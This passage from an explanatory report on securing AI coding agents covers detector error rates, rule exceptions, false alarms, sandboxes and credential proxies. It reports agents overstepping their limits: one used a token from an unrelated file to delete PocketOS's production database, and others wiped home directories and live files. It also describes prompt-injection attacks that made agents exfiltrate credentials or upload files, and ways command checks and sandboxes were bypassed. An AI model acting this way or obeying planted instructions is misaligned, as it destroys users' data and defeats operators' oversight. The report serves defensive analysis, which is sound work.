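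Attackers target agents on real endpoints. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security company Forever found an instruction file planted on a customer's computer, meant to make Codex install a malicious package.

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested whether system records can separate hijacked agents from legitimate ones. They examined 21 runs in which planted content made an agent alter its own memory, instructions or settings, and 21 clean runs of the same tasks. Process ancestry in the records correctly identified the agent as the actor in all 42 runs, so it could not distinguish the hijacked runs from the clean ones.

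The researchers also tried detectors that use other evidence, on a larger set of attacks and 60 separate clean runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE | Changes to protected files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Fixed rules about system events | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
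| Statistical model for each type of work | Unusual size or timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Similar features, learned from examples | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

The last two could be applied to only 23 of the 55 attacks, so the decision tree caught 27% of the full set. If 1 run in 100 were an attack and the mix of attacks stayed the same, only about 5% of the tree's alarms would be correct.

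These attacks are especially hard to classify because an agent has to update its own memory as part of normal work. Few coding tasks require the browser's saved passwords, so a rule about those could be more selective. But when an agent often has a good reason to take the same action, the agent's name and the type of action aren't enough to identify an attack.

### Narrower exceptions, correlation and context

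The Hacker News suggests narrowing the rules about execution rather than exempting an agent from every rule. An exception could depend on the agent's parent process, its workspace or temporary folder, or the reputation of the download source. Credential rules would still apply to both agents and people.

In Codex's case, an exception for installers from python.org would have allowed the download, and the rule would still have blocked a program from an unknown site. A hijacked agent could use the exception too, but only to fetch a genuine Python installer. An exception for everything in the agent's workspace would leave much weaker protection, because a hijacked agent can usually write files there.

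Many exceptions depend on something an attacker controls. Dhananjeyan and U (2026) studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products draw on, in *The Exclusion Ratchet*. Any ordinary process could match 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file path if it had a suitable file name. Another 33.0% depended on a protected location, where an attacker would need extra privileges to write.

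A detection rule can also use process ancestry to highlight an alert instead of suppressing it. One rule published by Elastic finds endpoint alerts with an AI agent among the process's ancestors. It doesn't remove any false alarms, but it shows an analyst related alerts together, which would have helped with the Mac.

Correlating events can reduce the number of alerts but delays them. A rule might ignore a single credential read and raise an alert only if the same session then contacts an unfamiliar server. That would avoid alerts on many legitimate reads, but the secret may already have been stolen when the second event occurs. On the Mac, a rule that waited for the LaunchAgents would have fired after the password had been sent. Correlation therefore suits investigation better than prevention, unless the software can hold the last harmful step until it has checked the earlier ones.

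None of these methods supplies the user's request, which only the harness has. *ADR* combined endpoint records with session logs at Uber, and other systems take a similar approach. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a research prototype that matches a model's prompts and responses with the system events that follow. The prototype matches them by process ancestry, timing, and shared details such as a file name. Elastic collects the activity logs that Claude Code exports.

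Alspach (2026), in *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, interviewed Chris Corde, chief product officer of SentinelOne, an EDR company whose new product links prompts to later actions on the endpoint. Corde said the product can detect when an agent drifts from the user's intent, but he gave no error rates. Reading the prompt might well have settled the question about the Mac, if the developer had asked for the dashboard to be reachable from outside. Automated judgements about intent are less certain, as the consent errors in Anthropic's reviewer showed.

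Collecting context also reduces privacy. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company uses hooks to log its own employees' use of Cursor. It records commands and file paths but deliberately leaves out prompts, model responses and file contents. According to Elastic, this limit made engineers more willing to accept the logging, but investigators therefore have no record of what an engineer asked the agent to do.

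### What false alarms cost

Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools. Monthly AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. In the version republished by The Hacker News, Intezer classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running without its permission checks, and 0.02% as real attacks. That works out at roughly 68,700 harmless alerts, 4,200 risks and 15 attacks.

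These figures are shares of alerts, so 94.1% isn't a false positive rate. It also isn't unusual for security work. Dhananjeyan and U cite measurements from one security operations centre where 0.01% of alerts were true attacks and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. AI-related alerts may be no worse than other alerts, but they add to the total. Intezer worries that they bury the genuine risks, though it has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for investigating alerts.

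A false block wastes a developer's time and may lead them to remove the check. Elastic's hooks could have blocked actions, but the company chose only to log them at first, reasoning that "an agent rollout that slows developers down gets uninstalled."

Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May 2026 have included a denial by auto mode's reviewer, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate work. The figure doesn't distinguish correct denials from mistaken ones, and mistakes alone could explain it. At the 0.4% false positive rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false denial, if errors are independent. Gusto's sessions may be shorter or the reviewer may have improved, so some of the denials could be correct.

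Few organisations seem to block automatically. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 11% of 418 IT and security professionals said their organisation automatically blocks actions outside an agent's scope. Another 38% said such actions require human approval, and 24% said they must be logged. The January 2026 survey covered AI agents of all kinds, not just coding agents on endpoints. Token Security, which sells agent security products, paid for it and helped write the questions. The published results don't explain why so few organisations block automatically. Some may fear false alarms, and others may lack the software to block.

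When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exception, and the exception tends to stay. Dhananjeyan and U found that over nine years, maintainers of the SigmaHQ rule collection added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique, which suggests that maintainers don't review the riskiest exceptions first.

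Someone adds an exception when the false alarms are a nuisance and their cause is known. Removing it later requires knowing why it was added and whether anyone still depends on it. In one case, maintainers added an exception for a single Windows program to a rule against stealing credentials from memory, and every organisation that downloaded the new version also received the exception.

An old exception isn't necessarily wrong, since the harmless program it allows may still be in use. The counts are also approximate, because software identified the changes, and about 17% of those it flagged in a hand-checked sample were misidentified. But coding agents are likely to lead to many more exceptions. Sophos has already adjusted a rule more than five years old because agents write PowerShell in a style that once suggested an attacker. Expiry dates and named owners, which help with policy exceptions,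 would help here too.

### Why the records give no false positive rate

Sophos's records contain only actions that matched a rule, so they lack the total number of harmless actions, which is needed to calculate a false positive rate. The charts would look the same whether agents had set off those rules on 100 machines or 100,000, as long as the proportions were the same.

Elastic's Cursor logs come closer to a total count of actions. In about two months, they recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines, with roughly four file reads for every shell command. The number of actions is smaller, because one shell command can produce an event before it runs and others afterwards. At about 217,000 events a day, even a rule that fired wrongly on 1 event in 10,000 would produce about 22 false alarms daily across the company.

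But nobody labelled those events as harmful or harmless. Agents read `.env` files constantly because projects keep connection settings there, and Elastic suggests learning each machine's normal level first. If a machine usually has about four credential-type reads a day, then 20 in an hour outside the project would deserve attention. This kind of baseline can reveal a sudden search for secrets, but not one unwanted read among the usual four. It will also include any overreaching an agent was already doing when the measurements began.

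A company could estimate the missing rates by combining hook logs, which would give the number of actions, with EDR logs, which would show which actions set off a rule. Investigators would then need to ask developers about a random sample of the alerts while the developers still remembered what they wanted. To find dangerous actions that the rules missed, investigators would also need to sample actions that raised no alert. Dangerous actions appear to be rare, so this second sample would need to be very large to include even a few.

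## Incident reports and security reviews: what action checks miss

In incident reports, the person who lost the data often explains what they wanted done, which endpoint logs rarely record. A reader can then go through the events in order and work out which check had enough information to intervene.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes. When it found a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk hosted by the cloud company Railway.

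The agent needed a token for Railway's API and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also permitted every other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production data in nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

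Railway eventually recovered the database, and the customer has all its data back, according to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about Railway's design. Crane says its tokens couldn't be limited at all, while Abdelwahab lists narrower token types but concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Both agree that the token had far more authority than its job required, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Deleting it in Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo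 the deletion.

Different checks could have recognised the danger at different steps.

| Step | Fixed rules on the endpoint | Model reviewer that has the user's request | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks for another token | Only if a rule covers that file | Yes, if it reviews the search | No |
| Agent requests the deletion | Only if a rule covers this API operation | Probably, since no one asked for a deletion | Yes, with a narrower token |
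| The volume holds live data | No | Not from the request, which gives only an identifier | Yes |
| The backups become unavailable | No | No | Yes |

Fixed rules would have had few signs of risk to detect. CARE, for example, allows a plain web request unless something else about the command looks suspicious. A list of secret files helps only if it includes the file that holds the token, and people tend to forget about tokens in files that nobody thinks of as secret.

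A model reviewer had a better chance of blocking these actions. The token search closely resembles the one in Anthropic's incident log, which Claude Code's auto mode should block. Auto mode doesn't review calls to the built-in file reader, so it could have missed the search if the agent used that tool. But the deletion request would have matched its rules against irreversible loss and against using a credential found by searching. Still, auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test.

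The agent's prompt contained rules against destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

Railway has since changed its API so that all deletions wait 48 hours. This protection doesn't depend on anyone judging the agent's intentions.

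### Deletions on the user's own computer

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent in Codex had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup. The agent apparently mistook the value of `$HOME`, the variable that holds the directory's location. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who had investigated a handful of such reports and found that the model typically tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when Codex had full access, with no sandbox and no Auto-review. These cases mostly show what happens when the checks are off, so they are weak evidence of what the checks miss.

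In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory while Claude was testing a script that cleans up after other agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The test checked whether the script's safeguard would recognise the home directory as a dangerous target, and it did. The test's own cleanup step, which the safeguard didn't cover, then reused the variable that held the target and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other records.

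Another case, from September, rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so its details are less certain. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the live files. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another location, in this case the live files. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent's cleanup script was supposed to avoid symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link. The script followed the junctions and, in 103 seconds, deleted 48,218 live files along with the 7,332 files it was meant to delete.

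It also deleted the project's Git history, so the developer couldn't restore the files from it. Auto mode relies on version control to make unreviewed project edits safe, but this protection is much weaker if the only copy of the history is on the same disk.

### Why incident counts don't give rates

Developers also publish successes. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

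- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- When a user asked for read-only billing access, the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

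Like the PocketOS deletion, each of the three actions was a step towards something the user wanted. The examples show that a reviewer can catch this sort of action. But Anthropic selected them, and neither three successes nor one disaster is enough to estimate the miss rate.

Larger collections have the same problem, because nobody knows how many actions they were drawn from. Of the 290 reports of file misuse in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 97 concerned Claude Code and 32 concerned Gemini. If Claude Code had three times as many users, the two would have about the same number of reports per user. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 public issue reports about coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures, which is 3.3% of issues, not of sessions. It rated 326 of the failures high or critical, but people are less likely to report minor ones.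 More than 65% arose during bug fixing and setup, which may be what people use agents for most.

The source of a report also affects what it covers. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incident records and had to correct 76 of them against more detailed sources. Of the 199 that met their criteria, 72 involved harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Another 89 were demonstrations by researchers, and all but one of those had an attacker. These figures don't show that attacks are rare in practice, because people may not notice that an attacker has copied their key, while a company will notice that its database is gone.

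Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, each with a control version that usually lacked only the suspected cause. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. These rates apply only when the hazard is present, and no one has measured how often agents encounter it.

### Four ways a check fails

A check may misread the request. The shell interprets variables, quotation marks and links before it runs a command, so a rule-based classifier has to predict the result. If the prediction is wrong, the shell performs a different action from the one the classifier approved. CVE-2025-66032, a vulnerability that Anthropic has since fixed, let some commands bypass Claude Code's check for read-only commands. Filters that judged a command's text rather than its effect were a factor in 52 of the 290 reports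 in the study. A model reviewer can also misread a request, usually by wrongly concluding that the user gave permission.

Often the action takes effect through a route that no one checks. This was the most common weakness in the harnesses in that study, with 77 reports in which rules for the built-in tools didn't apply to the shell. Other examples are the Python interpreter on an allowlist and auto mode's unreviewed project edits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed project material before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, a program named in the project's settings could start before the user consented to anything.

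In other cases the harm comes from a sequence of steps that each look harmless on their own. An agent may write a few lines to a start-up file, and an ordinary program may run them an hour later. Anthropic's reviewer is supposed to assess a script's contents when the agent runs it, but that doesn't help if a program outside the harness runs the file. Tether's labels on data are one way to connect the steps.

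Finally, the target can change between the check and the execution. Suppose a check approves deleting a folder, but another process then replaces the folder with a link to somewhere else, so the approval no longer holds when the deletion starts. The change can also come weeks later, since, as Anthropic points out, the supplier of a remote tool can change what the tool does after the user has approved it. One remedy for tools is to approve a fingerprint of the exact contents, so that any change cancels the approval.

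### Complete mediation

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described complete mediation, a principle that addresses several of these failures. It requires a system to check the authority for every access to every object, and its designers to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. A harness can't do this for shell commands, because it checks the request to start a program but not each file the program then opens.

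The kernel is better placed to block risky actions, because a program can't open a file or a network connection without going through it. A sandbox also restricts the programs a command starts, because each new process inherits its parent's limits and can't remove them. NVIDIA recommends operating-system controls for this reason. The kernel also checks access when the program opens the file, which leaves much less time for the target to change.

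The kernel controls access only on its own computer. In the PocketOS case, it would have registered an encrypted connection to Railway, much like one for a legitimate deployment. Railway's servers were the right place to check deletion requests, and they did check every one, but this request carried a valid token that had too much authority.

### What NVIDIA's reviewers found

*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of work on agents by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants. The team kept finding agents that the wrong people could use, tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing connections and secrets in plain text.

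Instructions to the model and reviews by a second model gave limited protection. Agents regularly complied when testers claimed to be administrators or debugging. Model reviewers also tended to accept package installations and test runs because ordinary development needs both, though either can run an attacker's code. The team therefore wants the main controls outside the model, where persuading the model cannot change them. It suggests a hardened sandbox, such as Docker or NVIDIA's own OpenShell, for isolation.

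It also recommends denying all network access except to a short list of addresses. Where such limits existed, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They still obtained secrets, because the agent could read them and eventually repeated them in the chat. A network limit therefore isn't enough if the agent can read the secret and talk to the attacker.

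Earlier guidance from NVIDIA adds that agents shouldn't be able to change the configuration files for hooks, extensions and the agent's own instructions, even inside the project. Programs named in these files often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit the files may be able to escape it. NVIDIA recommends that users make such edits themselves, and that agents not be allowed to make them even with approval.

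NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each attack worked. Most of the agents were chat assistants on a company network, so the findings about who could use them matter less for an agent on one developer's laptop, but the findings about secrets and network access apply directly.

An exercise at Anthropic supports the case for controls outside the model. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with an instruction to send the contents of `~/.aws/credentials` to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request is poorly suited to catching this attack, because the instruction came from the user. Auto mode's later hard deny for exfiltration should block it, but a model still has to recognise the action as exfiltration.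 A sandbox that can't read the file, or a network rule that doesn't allow the address, would stop it every time.

Network rules can also be too broad. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, needs access to Anthropic's API to work. An outside researcher showed that a planted file containing an attacker's API key could make the agent upload the user's files through that API to the attacker's account. The API's address was on the allowlist, so the network proxy, a program that relays and filters traffic, let the upload through. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function available there.

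### Limiting what a credential can do

Short-lived credentials expire soon after the task that needs them. If the PocketOS token had expired once the domain work was done, the agent could not have used it. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse during the task, so the token's scope matters just as much. Restricting the token to domain changes would also have prevented the deletion, even if the token never expired. NVIDIA recommends limiting both lifetime and scope, and revoking the token as soon as the task is complete.

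A credential proxy runs outside the sandbox and holds the real key. The agent never receives the key, so it can't print or copy it even if hijacked. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy checks the request, adds the key and forwards it.

However, an agent can still use the key through the proxy. If a proxy had added PocketOS's token to every request for Railway, the agent could have deleted the volume without finding a token. The proxy therefore has to check the operation as well as the destination, and like other action checks, it can misclassify a request. It is also a valuable target because it may hold the keys to many services.

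Anthropic's established sandboxing software held up but its custom proxy failed, which suggests caution about writing custom security components. The repaired proxy passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Cowork's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and each session gets a limited token that can be revoked separately.

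### The case for action checks

A sandbox can't identify a permitted deletion as a mistake, because it has no information about which files the user wants to keep. In the junction case, a sandbox would have saved the live files only if they were outside the folders the agent could change. A reviewer with access to the conversation had the instruction to leave those files alone, but it would also have had to notice where the junctions led.

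Strict isolation also interferes with legitimate work, as the trials with network access switched off showed. Badly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. They blocked tests and builds while leaving the files inside them exposed. Some harnesses then offer to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts, users may turn it off. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Isolation can also hide an agent from security staff. Endpoint detection software can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators get event logs only afterwards.

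Some mistakes get past both approaches. Wang and colleagues recreated a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In their version, the project's tests share a database with the live site and recreate one of its tables, so running them erases 1,206 live records. The agents ran the tests and erased the records in about half the sessions. Developers expect an agent to run tests after fixing a bug, the command looks harmless, and a sandbox that lets the tests reach their database also lets them erase it. Giving the tests a separate database removed the problem.

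No harm occurred in the rebuilt incidents when a simulated user had to confirm actions, but that user approved only what the task required. Real people are less reliable, as the tester study showed. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence also reduced harm, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But whoever writes the warning must already know about the hazard, and in the Replit case that person could have separated the databases instead.

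When neither a check nor a boundary can identify a mistake, it helps if the user can undo it. The file-misuse study introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it. Like Railway's 48-hour delay, this works for deletions and overwrites. It can't recover a password that has already left the computer, so credential reads still need a control that acts before the read.
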